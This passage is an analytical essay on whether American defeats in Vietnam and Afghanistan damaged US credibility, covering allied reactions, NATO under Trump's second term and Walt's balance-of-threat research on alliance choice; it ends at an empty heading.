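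Cambodia's history weakens the argument further. The 1995 article assumes that the Khmer Rouge would have taken power alongside Hanoi in 1965. But they did not begin their armed revolt until 1968, and they were a small force until the coup and invasion of 1970. A withdrawal in 1965 would probably have left Sihanouk in Phnom Penh, making whatever concessions to Hanoi he had to. If the war gave Thailand more time, it may have harmed Cambodia in the process.

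Defenders of the war also tend to compare it with a complete American departure from the region. Washington could have spent less by giving up South Vietnam and continuing to support its neighbours, and it had some experience of how this might work. Moïse quotes Donald Heath, the American ambassador in Indochina, who wrote in the early 1950s that "only the blind" could doubt that communists would immediately engulf Southeast Asia if France gave up the fight. France gave up in 1954, and the communists took North Vietnam. Over the next ten years, however, Thailand joined SEATO, the Philippine rebellion ended, and Malaya became independent under an anti-communist government. The United States and Britain supported all three with money, weapons, advisers and, in Malaya, British troops, but without an American army fighting in Vietnam.

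## Whether defeat cost the United States its credibility, from Saigon to NATO in 2026

In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, assigned percentages to American aims in Vietnam. He gave 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor, 20 percent to keeping South Vietnam and the territory around it out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better life for the South Vietnamese. The political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo cited the 70 percent figure in a 2016 article for War on the Rocks. By McNaughton's weighting, the survival of non-communist governments in Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia bears on only a fifth of the case for the war.

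Most of the case rested on fears that the adversary would grow bolder and allies would lose heart. Americans were already arguing about these fears as Saigon fell. Earl Ravenal (1975) wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the Ford administration blamed Congress and predicted the worst, while its opponents answered that Vietnam had little to do with America's position elsewhere and that leaving might even improve it. Ravenal, a former Pentagon official, thought the old fears might be partly true.

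### What Soviet observers concluded

In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), the political scientist Ted Hopf tested the first fear by reading what Soviet leaders and specialists said and wrote about events in the Third World. American deterrence theory predicted that they would lower their estimate of American resolve after each Soviet gain and raise it after each Soviet loss.

Hopf counted Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua as Soviet gains. The Soviet losses he studied were Ghana in 1966, where the army overthrew a president friendly to Moscow, the Middle East between 1967 and 1980, and Grenada, which American troops invaded in 1983. He found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions from American conduct in these outlying places about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. He judged that deterrence theory failed the test of Vietnam and an easier test in Iran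 and Nicaragua, and that the Soviet losses gave it only mixed support. He considered the Middle East a success for deterrence, but the theory had to be broadened to explain it. The invasion of Grenada worked, in his view, but was unnecessary and inferior to other methods. Hopf concluded that fighting in the Third World to impress Moscow had been unnecessary and counterproductive.

Soviet leaders wrote their speeches for an audience, so the speeches are imperfect evidence of what they believed. A leader who wanted good relations with Washington had reason not to gloat. But Soviet propagandists also had strong reason to tell Europeans that American protection was worthless, so it is significant that they did not draw this lesson from Vietnam.

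In *The "Lessons" of Vietnam and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1981), William Zimmerman and Robert Axelrod independently counted the lessons Soviet writers drew from the war. They coded 1,585 statements, containing more than 70 different lessons, from eleven newspapers and eight journals. The sample ran from December 1972 to February 1973, when the United States signed the Paris peace agreement and prepared to leave. Only two statements expressed a reverse version of the American domino theory. The most common lessons differed from those Americans drew, and would not have warned Soviet leaders against intervening in Afghanistan. One frequent lesson was that the Vietnamese had won through will and courage, which newspapers repeated almost as a ritual.

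The period studied came two years before the fall of Saigon, so it cannot show how Soviet writers interpreted that event. Zimmerman and Axelrod also found large differences between publications, many of which belonged to particular Soviet institutions. Writers for a military newspaper and a foreign policy journal could interpret the same war differently, so "what Moscow learned" is a slightly misleading phrase.

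Soviet behaviour after 1975 seems to fit Hopf's argument less well. Cuban troops with Soviet arms helped one side win in Angola and then fought for Ethiopia against Somalia, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Dunn's *Soviet Involvement in the Third World*, a US Army War College paper of June 1980, listed recent successes for Marxist-Leninist forces in Angola, Ethiopia, South Yemen and the three countries of Indochina. Soviet leaders were pleased with their position. Daniel Papp's *Toward an Estimate of the Soviet Worldview*, written in the late 1970s, reported their claim that the Kremlin had a voice in all but a few major international issues, and added that Western leaders reluctantly agreed.

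These events fit the fear of a bolder adversary, but several of them have other explanations. Angola became a battlefield because Portugal's 1974 revolution ended Portuguese rule there. The Soviet Union also had more transport aircraft and ships than in the 1960s, so it could now supply a war in Africa. The historian Vladislav Zubok, in *Soviet Overreach, 1973–1979*, puts much of the blame on Leonid Brezhnev's failing health. As Brezhnev lost control of foreign policy, bureaucratic and ideological pressures led the Soviet Union to drift and overreach. War on the Rocks' *Moscow's Clients from Kabul to Damascus* disputes the popular story that President Jimmy Carter's weakness brought Soviet troops into Afghanistan, and warns that perceptions of strength and weakness are often wrong. By 1980 the optimism was fading too. The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic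 Decline and Great Power Politics*, finds apprehension about relative Soviet power in the Politburo's records for that year.

Vietnam probably did matter in Angola, and more directly than through reputation. In December 1975 the Senate voted to stop covert aid to the factions fighting the Soviet-backed side, partly because senators feared another Vietnam. A Soviet official could read about the vote and correctly conclude that the Americans would not fight in Angola. That conclusion is compatible with Hopf's findings, since it concerned American willingness to fight in poor countries, not to defend Berlin. But it also means that defeat in Vietnam made some Soviet interventions safer, as American officials had feared, even if it did not endanger Western Europe.

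Jervis considered the same years in *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982). He agreed that the Soviet Union had acted against American interests since 1975, that Europeans had voiced doubts about American protection and that Third World governments had been troublesome. But he saw no sharp break, because all of this had happened before Vietnam as well. He also pointed out that observers could have taken the war as evidence of American resolve, since the United States had fought for years over a country of little value to it before losing. A Soviet planner might reasonably have wondered how much more it would do for West Germany.

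### Why past retreats may count for little

Two books offered general reasons to expect Hopf's result. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) drew on psychology and the crises before the First World War to argue that people explain behaviour they dislike by the other side's character, and behaviour they like by circumstances. A state that backs down does what its adversary wants, so the adversary attributes the retreat to circumstances and doesn't expect another. A state that abandons an ally does what its other allies presumably dislike, so they may blame its character.

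| Who is watching | The state stands firm | The state backs down |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary | Unwelcome: a reputation for resolve can form | Welcome: no reputation for weakness forms |
| An ally | Welcome: the state gets no credit | Unwelcome: the state may get a reputation for disloyalty |

If Mercer is right, defeat in Vietnam should not have emboldened the Soviet Union, though it might have worried allies. Fighting on would not have reassured those allies, because they would have assumed the United States stayed loyal because of its interests in Vietnam.

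Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) looked at what leaders said to each other in private during crises, using German assessments of Britain and France in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He found that leaders judged a threat by whether the other side had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, rather than by whether it had backed down before. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev twice set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American officials kept taking his threats seriously.

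Hitler is a difficult case for the sceptics because he seems to have judged his enemies by a past retreat. In August 1939 he told his generals that their enemies were "little worms" and that he had seen them at Munich. He was addressing officers who were nervous about war, so he had an obvious motive to belittle the enemy, and one remark is not enough to overturn the archival evidence. But it shows why American leaders who remembered the 1930s found the sceptics' view hard to believe. Mikhail Gorbachev also worried about Soviet standing when he considered leaving Afghanistan.

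### The statistical reply

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that a past retreat changes what an adversary believes about a state's interests. They think the sceptics looked for this effect in the wrong place. Once a leader has decided that Britain cares little about its colonies, he will say so without mentioning the retreats that convinced him. A historian who reads the crisis documents will then find talk of interests and conclude that reputation played no part. The effect should also be easiest to see before a crisis, when a government decides whether to start one.

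Their example is the Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had always dealt with such disputes without using force, most recently in Rhodesia. The junta therefore expected no military response. A historian who read only the documents written after the invasion would find no direct sign of this reasoning. The junta also misjudged Britain, which sent a fleet and retook the islands. Britain's past retreats thus encouraged the attack but did not reliably predict how Britain would respond.

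To test the argument more widely, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a record of 2,332 military incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, including threats to use force, displays of force, border violations and fighting. For every pair of countries in every year, they asked whether the first had started a dispute with the second. They gave a country a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had used force and won. Each score started at 1 the year after the dispute and fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero. They allowed for differences in power, distance, democracy, alliances and great-power status, and later for how often the target got into disputes.

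| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against no yielding in ten years | More than 2.5 times as likely |
| The same, allowing for how often the country is in disputes | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out the country it yielded to | About 60 percent more likely |
| Yielded over territory, then challenged over territory | More than 15 times as likely |
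| No victory by force in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 percent more likely |

The third row matters most for the domino theory because it concerns countries that had only watched. It contradicts the strongest sceptical claim, that observers learn nothing from a retreat. A change of leader did not eliminate the effect. But yielding in other kinds of dispute had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on new territorial challenges. The results therefore give little support to the old belief that a retreat over one issue in Asia invites an attack over a different one in Europe, and the paper acknowledges that its evidence falls short of that strong version.

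A country in temporary trouble, with a divided government or a mutinous army, is more likely both to yield and to attract challengers. One version of the test removes permanent differences between pairs of countries by comparing each pair only with itself at different times. But a temporary weakness that doesn't show up in any index of military strength could still produce part of the result.

Even if the whole effect is real, it may be small compared with the harm done by a war. If each of 150 countries has a 0.1 percent chance of challenging a given state in any year, that state can expect 0.15 challenges a year. A 60 percent increase adds 0.09 in the first year. If the effect then fades over ten years in step with the reputation score, the total is about half an extra challenge in a decade. A superpower starts from a higher risk, and at ten times the risk there would be about five extra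 challenges. Nobody died in most of the disputes in the data. Fighting a long war to avoid a few of them would therefore probably do more harm than it prevented, unless one of them would have been a major crisis, such as one over Berlin.

The study also leaves out cases like Vietnam. Its measure of a bad reputation covers only countries that gave in without using force, and the United States fought for years before it gave up. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo chose clear cases because a country that fights and loses may look either weak or resolute. They mention Egypt in 1973, which lost to Israel on the battlefield but gained politically by showing that it was willing to fight. Their results support a warning against giving in without a fight, but don't show whether a president already at war should keep fighting.

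In her reply for War on the Rocks, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain agreed that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country in order to coerce another. The argument returned over Syria and Ukraine, when critics of the reputation argument again held that power and interests explained what adversaries did (Harvey and Mitton 2016). Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler reviewed the newer work in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2021) and saw the two camps moving towards agreement that reputation matters, with more attention to when it does.

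### How allies saw the war in Vietnam

American officials assumed that allies wanted to see the United States stand firm in Vietnam. In *Divided Priorities* (2018), Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel checked this against the allies' official statements, private conversations and declassified documents. They report in a summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Britain, France and West Germany feared from the start that Vietnam would use up forces needed in Europe. As the war dragged on, these allies began to fear what Krebs and Spindel call unconscious abandonment, meaning that Americans would come home too tired of war to be willing to defend anyone else.

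Even British leaders, though loyal in public, privately began to consider a Western Europe outside American protection. West Germany, which was more exposed, went further and sought closer defence ties with France. From 1966, a new coalition under Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger, with Willy Brandt as foreign minister, also improved relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Krebs and Spindel attribute the fall of Kiesinger's pro-American predecessor, Ludwig Erhard, to Washington's insistence that he support the Vietnam War.

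They probably overstate Vietnam's role here. Erhard's coalition broke up over the budget, and payments for American troops in Germany were only one of the budget's problems. West Germans also had their own strong reasons to talk to the East, since the Berlin Wall had divided families since 1961. Still, their argument holds if the war only made matters worse. American officials expected frightened allies to turn to accommodation if the United States left Vietnam, but West Germany began doing so while American troop numbers in Vietnam were rising. The new policy did not lead to defection. West Germany stayed in NATO, and American troops stayed in West Germany.

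Marina Henke raises a different objection in *Article Review 112* (2019). She agrees that allies rarely support their protector's distant wars, but thinks governments hardly ever start such wars to show resolve. In her view, Krebs and Spindel are refuting a theory that few governments have acted on. For Vietnam, McNaughton's 70 percent is strong evidence against her, since he wrote it in a private memorandum. But Henke also cites historians who argue that Kennedy and Johnson worried more about their own credibility than about their country's, so an official who wrote of America's reputation may well have been thinking of his president's.

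Henke is more useful on the allies that did send troops. In the Korean War, the Philippines received $48 million for deploying about 1,500 men, or roughly $32,000 a soldier. Thailand sent about 1,200 and obtained agreements on economic and military aid, and Ethiopia asked for equipment for several divisions. Acheson told the British that their relations with Washington would be in real danger if they sent no ground troops. Henke finds similar bargains in the Vietnam War. A government's decision to send troops to Vietnam was therefore poor evidence that its faith in America depended on the war.

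### Reliable to whom?

In *What Allies Want* (2020), the Australian scholar Iain Henry distinguishes loyalty from reliability, which helps explain the allies' reactions. A loyal ally supports its partners as they expect. A partner considers an ally reliable if the two agree on which interests matter and how to pursue them. An unreliable protector may fail to come when needed, or may drag its ally into an unwanted war. Loyalty to one ally can thus make a state less reliable to another.

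Henry tests this on the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954 and 1955. Communist China was shelling small islands, chiefly Quemoy and Matsu, that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government held near the mainland, more than a hundred miles from Taiwan. American leaders feared that abandoning the islands would break up their Asian alliances. But Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan feared being pulled into a war with China and wanted the Nationalists to leave the islands. Of the seven allies Henry examines, only South Korea and the Philippines wanted a firmer stand.

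The United States was loyal to Taiwan in some ways and disloyal in others. It signed a defence treaty with Taiwan and threatened China with nuclear weapons, but it broke a promise to announce a guarantee of Quemoy and later tried to talk Chiang into withdrawing. The five cautious allies had been pressing for this disloyalty and did not take it as a sign that America would abandon them too. Henry concludes that President Eisenhower backed down partly because loyalty to Taiwan was damaging alliances he valued more. The allies had also just seen Washington back down over Indochina in 1954, yet they did not expect it to do the same over Taiwan.

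Mercer's theory fits South Korea and the Philippines, as Henry acknowledges. Neither was reassured by the treaty or the nuclear threats, and both treated American caution over the islands as a warning about the future. South Korean newspapers accused Eisenhower of risking the alienation of America's "only real friends in the Far East". But neither country changed sides, and neither had a good alternative to the American alliance. Washington could therefore easily take their loyalty for granted, and we can infer little from it about what an ally with better alternatives would have done.

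One crisis is a narrow basis for a general theory, and a scholar who infers an ally's interests from its behavior can use reliability to explain almost any reaction. In this case, though, the governments had stated their interests in advance. The theory also fits Vietnam fairly well, because the war affected allies differently. Thailand had good reason to adjust when the Americans left a war on its border, while a West German government could feel relieved.

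Some allies that doubted their protector responded by balancing, either with the protector itself or with a neighbour, rather than abandoning it. Henry reports that after American troops left South Korea in 1949, Japan sent a secret delegation to Washington to say that it wanted American forces to stay in Japan once the occupation ended. When President Carter planned in the 1970s to reduce the number of American troops in South Korea, Japan and South Korea began to cooperate more closely, despite their dislike of each other.

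### Kabul in 2021

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, as the last American forces were leaving and the Afghan army collapsed. Many commentators argued, as others had in 1975, that defeat had cost the United States its credibility. The following month in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, Krebs and Spindel quoted the Republican Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, who said the withdrawal showed America's friends that they could not depend on the United States. Chinese propagandists told Taiwan much the same.

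Allied politicians were angry. A leading candidate to succeed Angela Merkel as German chancellor called the departure from Afghanistan NATO's biggest debacle since its creation, and the European Union's foreign affairs chief, Josep Borrell, spoke of a catastrophe for Western credibility. But the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament that none of the allies had any appetite for staying. Krebs and Spindel found that European complaints were mostly about haste, poor consultation and the Afghans left behind. In their view, allies worried more about an endless war than about the withdrawal, which freed American forces to defend Europe and Asia.

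What allies and prospective allies did after Kabul fell is a better test of American credibility than commentary written within weeks by people applying theories they had already published. In September 2021 Australia announced that it would obtain nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, tying itself to Washington for decades. The talks had begun before Kabul fell, and Australia continued them afterward. In May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO. Both had stayed out of the alliance throughout the Cold War, but they sought an American guarantee nine months after the defeat that had supposedly shown such guarantees to be worthless.

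Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the best evidence that the withdrawal from Afghanistan cost the United States credibility. Days after Kabul fell, Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said in an interview that Ukrainians who relied on America could expect to be abandoned in the same way. He may have been trying to demoralise them, but he may also have believed it. However, Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine that spring, and its quarrel with Kyiv long predated the withdrawal. Ukraine was also not a treaty ally of the United States, and President Joe Biden had said publicly that he would not send troops to fight there, so Vladimir Putin could expect America to stay out of the fighting whatever had happened in Afghanistan.

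### NATO during Trump's second term

Saigon and Kabul were defeats in places that most allies considered secondary. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump has given allies a more direct reason for doubt by questioning the American promise to defend them. Early in his second term, his administration said it was unwilling to defend allies that did not pay enough, and it suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. Sukin and colleagues, in *Are the United States and Europe still allies?* (2025), summed up the lesson many allies took from those weeks as "You are on your own". On his way to a NATO summit in June 2025, Trump said his commitment to Article 5, the alliance's promise of mutual defence, depended on how one defined the article, but he affirmed the commitment at the summit.

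In *Retrenchment Signaling and the Erosion of NATO Credibility under Trump 2.0* (2026), Michal Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Marek Vranka, Ondrej Rosendorf and Isabelle Haynes tracked the effect on opinion for a year by repeatedly surveying the public in the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Canada and Russia, which NATO is meant to deter. They also surveyed members of the British and German parliaments. They asked about the other allies' promises as well as America's, so they could see whether faith in one replaced faith in the other.

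They found that the credibility of American commitments fell dramatically, that of the other allies rose more modestly, and that of NATO as a whole fell. An earlier version, *Retrenchment Signaling in Military Alliances* (2026), shows that the American decline was already dramatic within the first few months. British members of parliament, who have more influence on defence policy than the British public, were even more sceptical of the United States than the public was.

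Smetana and colleagues call the gap between the fall and the rise a "substitution deficit", and they expect it in any alliance that depends heavily on one member. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the United States provides 60 percent of an alliance's strength and the other members provide 40 percent. If observers think the United States is 80 percent likely to fight and the others 60 percent likely, an attacker should expect to meet 72 percent of the alliance's total strength. If the perceived likelihood drops to 50 percent for the United States and rises to 70 percent for the others, the expected strength falls to 58 percent. Even if the others were certain to fight, it would reach only 70 percent.

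In June 2025, according to UnHerd, 71 percent of Western Europeans in a Eurasia Group survey did not consider the United States a reliable guarantor of European security. In an analysis of the survey published by Lawfare, the organisation that conducted it noted that Western Europeans were rushing to arm themselves in contradictory ways.

The German Marshall Fund's *Withdrawing Credibility* (2026) reports that Washington decided in 2026 to withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany, not to deploy a long-range missile unit there, and to cancel the deployment of 4,000 soldiers to Poland. It considers the damage to credibility far more serious than the loss of the troops. Both countries were supposed to be model allies, but that did not protect them from the cuts. American officials have insisted that the nuclear guarantee is unaffected, but RUSI's *NATO 3.0* (2026) argues that fewer troops and hostile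 language make that guarantee harder to believe too.

No military defeat preceded this loss of faith, which is a problem for the argument that made Vietnam so important. Jervis could find no sharp break in how Europeans regarded American protection after the United States lost the war there. Half a century later, a president badly damaged their confidence in a few months, largely by what he said about the alliance. Henry's theory predicts this, because it holds that allies care most about American behaviour that bears on their own defence.

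It is harder to establish whether Russia has become bolder as a result. The EUISS (2025), the European Union's security think tank, warned that fewer American troops and doubts about the nuclear umbrella could tempt Moscow to test Europe's defences. In September 2025 around twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and three Russian fighter aircraft entered Estonia's. These may have been such tests, but Russian sabotage in Europe had already increased before Trump returned to office. The survey by Smetana and colleagues cannot settle the question, because its Russian respondents do not decide what Russia does.

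### What allies did with their doubts

European allies have mostly responded by rearming rather than making terms with Moscow. At the June 2025 summit, NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5 percent of national income on defence and related security. Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants a smaller American role abroad, regards the pledge as a step towards a Europe that can defend itself, though it cites reporting that the increase would not apply to everyone. Logan and Tausendfreund (2026), writing for the German Council on Foreign Relations, urge Europeans to build their own security arrangements because American reliability is now in doubt. Monika Sus (2026) describes how Europe and NATO have coped as *Functional Adaptation Without Much Love*.

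This is balancing against Russia, but lost faith in America explains only part of it. European defence budgets had been rising since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Trump had also demanded the 5 percent himself, so a government that agreed to it may have been trying to keep American protection rather than preparing to do without it. Many governments probably have both motives, and both lead to more weapons, not closer ties with Moscow. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, did cultivate Putin, but he had done so for many years before anyone doubted Article 5.

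China is a less clear case because it is a large trading partner and does not threaten to invade Europe or Canada. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, went to Beijing and agreed to lower tariffs on Chinese electric cars in return for better access for Canadian farm goods. This was accommodation, and Trump's tariffs and talk of annexing Canada helped to cause it by making such a deal more attractive. But Canada remained in NATO and was raising its defence spending, much as Thailand had opened relations with Beijing in 1975 without joining the communist camp.

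Europe's choice to arm also depends on its wealth and population. Henry notes that a weak state that fears abandonment may only be able to complain to its protector or conciliate the adversary. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and borders Russia. It can spend 5 percent of its national income on defence and still be unable to hold out alone. If it lost faith in the United States, its next decision would depend on whether Germany, Poland, Britain and the Nordic countries seemed likely to defend it instead.

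## Southwest Asia after 1979 and the wider studies of alliance choice

In 1979 the United States worried about its exposed partners south of the Soviet Union. In February the Iranian revolution overthrew the Shah, Washington's main ally on the Persian Gulf. In the last week of December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, which brought them to Pakistan's border and several hundred miles closer to the mouth of the Gulf. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Stephen Walt asked whether these events would push the Gulf states towards Moscow or lead them to ally with the United States and one another.

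Many American leaders in those years expected allies to lose faith in the United States if it looked weak. Asking for help for the Nicaraguan rebels in April 1983, President Reagan said that if the United States could not defend itself in Central America, "our credibility will collapse and our alliances will crumble". General Bernard Rogers, who commanded NATO's forces until 1987, said that if 100,000 American troops withdrew from Europe, the Europeans would start accommodating the East.

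The Gulf monarchies did not move into the Soviet camp. In May 1981 Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and the United Arab Emirates founded the Gulf Cooperation Council, and most of them quietly worked more closely with the American armed forces. Oman and the Emirates opened diplomatic relations with Moscow in 1985, a very mild form of accommodation. However, the council is imperfect evidence about fear of the Soviet Union, because its members were at least as afraid of revolutionary Iran. Syria did move closer to Moscow and signed a friendship treaty in October 1980, but its main worry was Israel, which it faced without Egypt after Egypt made peace in March 1979.

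### Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan

Walt's *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988) examines four states that lay on or near the Soviet border. All four had reasons to fear Soviet power and had received American help at some point, so they are reasonable cases in which to look for bandwagoning.

Pakistan was in the worst position. President Carter had cut off its aid in April 1979 over its nuclear programme, and in November a crowd burned down the American embassy in Islamabad. It now had the Soviet army on one side and a hostile India on the other. General Zia ul-Haq, its military ruler, kept talking to Moscow, but he also sheltered and armed the Afghan rebels. He dismissed Carter's offer of $400 million as "peanuts" and in 1981 accepted $3.2 billion from Reagan, along with the right to buy F-16 fighters. Zia was balancing against the Soviet Union, and he began when he had little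 reason to trust Washington, although he was also very well paid for it.

Turkey had been drifting away from the United States before 1979. Congress had stopped arms sales after Turkish troops invaded Cyprus in 1974, and Turkey had accepted Soviet economic aid. In 1978 its prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, argued that mutual confidence with neighbouring countries could protect Turkey at least as well as weapons. An American who believed the domino theory could have taken his words as the start of a defection. Walt finds that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan revived Turkish suspicions of Soviet aggression and reversed the drift. Turkey signed a new defence agreement with the United States in 1980.

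India stayed close to Moscow and abstained when the United Nations General Assembly condemned the invasion of Afghanistan. By Walt's definition this was still balancing, because India feared Pakistan and China, and the Soviet Union was its partner against both. India did not become more dependent on Moscow. The Soviet share of its arms imports fell from 82 percent in 1976–80 to 72 percent in 1979–83, and it also bought British-French and French combat aircraft. India then ordered Soviet MiG-29s in response to Pakistan's F-16s, which suggests that its leaders were thinking about Pakistan rather than which superpower was winning.

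Iran did leave the American side, and this was the largest loss. But the revolution caused the break, and Iran's new leaders had not concluded that the Soviet Union was winning. Ayatollah Khomeini called both superpowers "Satans". When Iraq invaded in 1980, Iran bought weapons from China, North Korea, Israel and, secretly, the United States. Walt thinks the Islamic Republic was probably more suspicious of Moscow than the Shah had been.

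None of the four governments aligned with the Soviet Union because of its success in Afghanistan. But the United States was increasing its forces in the region and offering money, so the years after 1979 do not show what these states would have done without American support. An earlier episode in Walt's study is better evidence of that.

In 1946 Soviet-backed governments controlled Iran's Azerbaijani and Kurdish regions. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation. He agreed to give the Soviet Union a share in northern oil if parliament approved, and in August he appointed three members of the communist Tudeh party to his cabinet. He and the Shah repeatedly asked the American ambassador, George Allen, what American support would mean in practice, and got cautious answers. By late September Qavam was considering a sharp change of policy because conciliation had brought him nothing.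 On 17 October the Shah ordered him to dismiss the Tudeh ministers. The United States announced a modest arms sale eleven days later, and Iranian troops retook Azerbaijan in December.

Walt concludes that American credibility had little to do with Iran's wish to balance. In 1949 the Shah told President Truman that Iran had always fought Russia "with her bare hands" and would do so with or without American help. But he was asking for help at the time. Walt also acknowledges that several historians think private encouragement from Allen, the ambassador, was crucial. Allen pressed Qavam to act against the Tudeh on 11 October and warned the Shah three days later, just before the dismissals. The episode shows that a weak state may resist without a guarantee, but not that Iran would have resisted if Allen had told it to make the best terms it could.

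Accommodation could also be a way of bargaining with Washington. Pakistan's prime minister, Liaquat Ali Khan, accepted an invitation to Moscow when he felt the Americans were taking him for granted. Washington then invited him too, and he cancelled the Moscow trip. Walt suspects that the Shah's talks about a non-aggression treaty with the Soviet Union in 1959 were a similar ploy. A government that seems about to defect may therefore be trying to get more from Washington, and officials who believe the domino theory will tend to give it more.

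### Threat and power

If states simply allied against the strongest power, much of the world should have allied against the United States after 1945. Most other rich countries sided with it instead. Walt reports that in 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent. By the 1980s the American alliance system had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet one and nearly twice its population.

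Walt's balance-of-threat theory explains this by separating how dangerous a state is from how strong it is. He measures threat by a state's aggregate power (its population, industry and armed forces), its proximity, its offensive capability and its perceived intentions, or how aggressive it appears to be. Proximity matters because armies lose strength with distance. Offensive capability is the ability to seize territory or topple a government, so a large tank force is more alarming than equally costly fortresses. Western Europe and Japan were far from the United States but close to a Soviet army built to move quickly, and they thought Soviet leaders more likely than American leaders to attack them.

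The theory also explains some alliances that were much stronger than their enemies. Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production at the start of the First World War, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria-Hungary. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together spent about 4.5 times as much on defence as Germany. These coalitions kept growing because their members feared German aggression, although Germany was the weaker side.

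This change matters for the domino theory because conquest raises several components of threat at once. A state that overruns its neighbour becomes stronger, moves closer to the next country and reveals aggressive intentions. If Walt is right, each conquest should therefore increase resistance. His theory predicts much less resistance when a distant country changes its government through an internal revolt, because the neighbours may not see the revolt as aggression.

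Perceived intentions are the hardest part of Walt's balance-of-threat theory to measure, and they allow it to explain opposite outcomes. Walt notes that in the late 1980s Iran answered an American naval build-up in the Gulf by improving its ties with Moscow, as the theory would predict. Had Iran improved its ties with Washington instead, the choice could have been explained by a greater fear of the nearby Soviet Union. The theory can be tested only where there is evidence of what a government feared before it chose an ally. In *Alliances, Balance, and Stability* (1991), the political scientist Glenn Snyder also questioned the idea of an imbalance of threat, because it implies that both sides are threatening, and it is odd to call a state dangerous when it is only defending itself.

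### The Middle Eastern count

The claim that bandwagoning is rare rests mainly on a larger study in Walt's 1987 book. Walt identified 36 alliances, formal and informal, made in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. They involved 86 decisions by individual governments, and he classed only a small minority of those decisions as bandwagoning. Most of the states that bandwagoned were weak and isolated.

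The region was a good place to study alliance choice because its alliances changed so often. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had charisma, a popular ideology and Soviet weapons. If success attracts followers, he should have attracted them after the Suez crisis of 1956, and Syria did merge with Egypt in 1958. But Iraq's new revolutionary government soon became Nasser's rival, Syria left the union in 1961, and Saudi Arabia and Jordan opposed him in Yemen's civil war. Walt concludes that an ideology calling for unity under one leader tends to divide its believers, because every other leader stands to lose power. Yugoslavia's and China's quarrels with the Soviet Union fit this conclusion well.

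He also found that neither foreign aid nor political penetration (the use of agents, advisers and propaganda) was a strong cause of alliances by itself. This weakens another version of the domino theory, in which Soviet arms shipments turn one recipient after another into a satellite.

This count has two weaknesses. The 86 decisions are not independent, since the same few governments made many of them, often in response to each other. Coding them also requires judging which threat a ruler feared most. On 30 May 1967 King Hussein of Jordan flew to Cairo and signed a defence pact with Nasser, who had been trying to undermine him for years. Hussein had good reason to fear both Nasser and Israel. The pact counts as balancing if he mainly feared Israel and as bandwagoning if he mainly feared Nasser.

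A list of alliances also leaves out states that stayed neutral or quietly made concessions. American officials often feared these outcomes, as when they predicted that Thailand or Burma would accommodate China. Walt's 1988 article uses looser categories. As Glenn Snyder notes, it treats balancing and bandwagoning as ideal types and allows that a state may align with one side while staying on cordial terms with the other. This is more realistic, but it means that a low rate of bandwagoning is no longer evidence of a low rate of accommodation.

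### When states do join the stronger side

Walt never claimed that bandwagoning was impossible. He identified three conditions that favour it:

- The state is weak. It can do little to change the outcome, so resistance brings a high risk and hardly any benefit.
- No useful allies are available. Even a government that wants to resist may give in if nobody will help.
- The war is already decided. Joining the loser is pointless, while joining the winner late may bring a share of the spoils or avert punishment.

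According to Schweller, Walt thinks that any one of these "may increase somewhat the likelihood of bandwagoning". When all three occur together, the effect can be dramatic. The events of 1940 and 1941 are about as close to falling dominoes as the alliance record offers. France surrendered in June 1940, Britain was fighting for survival, and the Soviet Union was taking territory from Romania. Hungary, Romania and Slovakia joined the Axis within five days that November, and Bulgaria followed in March 1941. Yugoslavia joined later that month, but officers overthrew its government two days later, and Germany invaded.

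Late in a war, states can join the winning side instead of opposing it. Turkey stayed out of the Second World War until 23 February 1945, when it declared war on Germany and Japan. The Allies had announced that only countries at war with the Axis by 1 March could attend the founding conference of the United Nations.

A superpower that withdraws from a region removes one of the conditions for balancing, the availability of allies. This is a problem for anyone who uses Walt's work to argue that America can safely leave. Walt would reply that regional states can often ally with one another, as the Gulf monarchies did, or with another great power, as Thailand did with China. But this depends on the region, and six small monarchies could not have stopped the Soviet army. His evidence is a better argument against fighting in places of little importance than against keeping alliances.

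### What *Dominoes and Bandwagons* concluded

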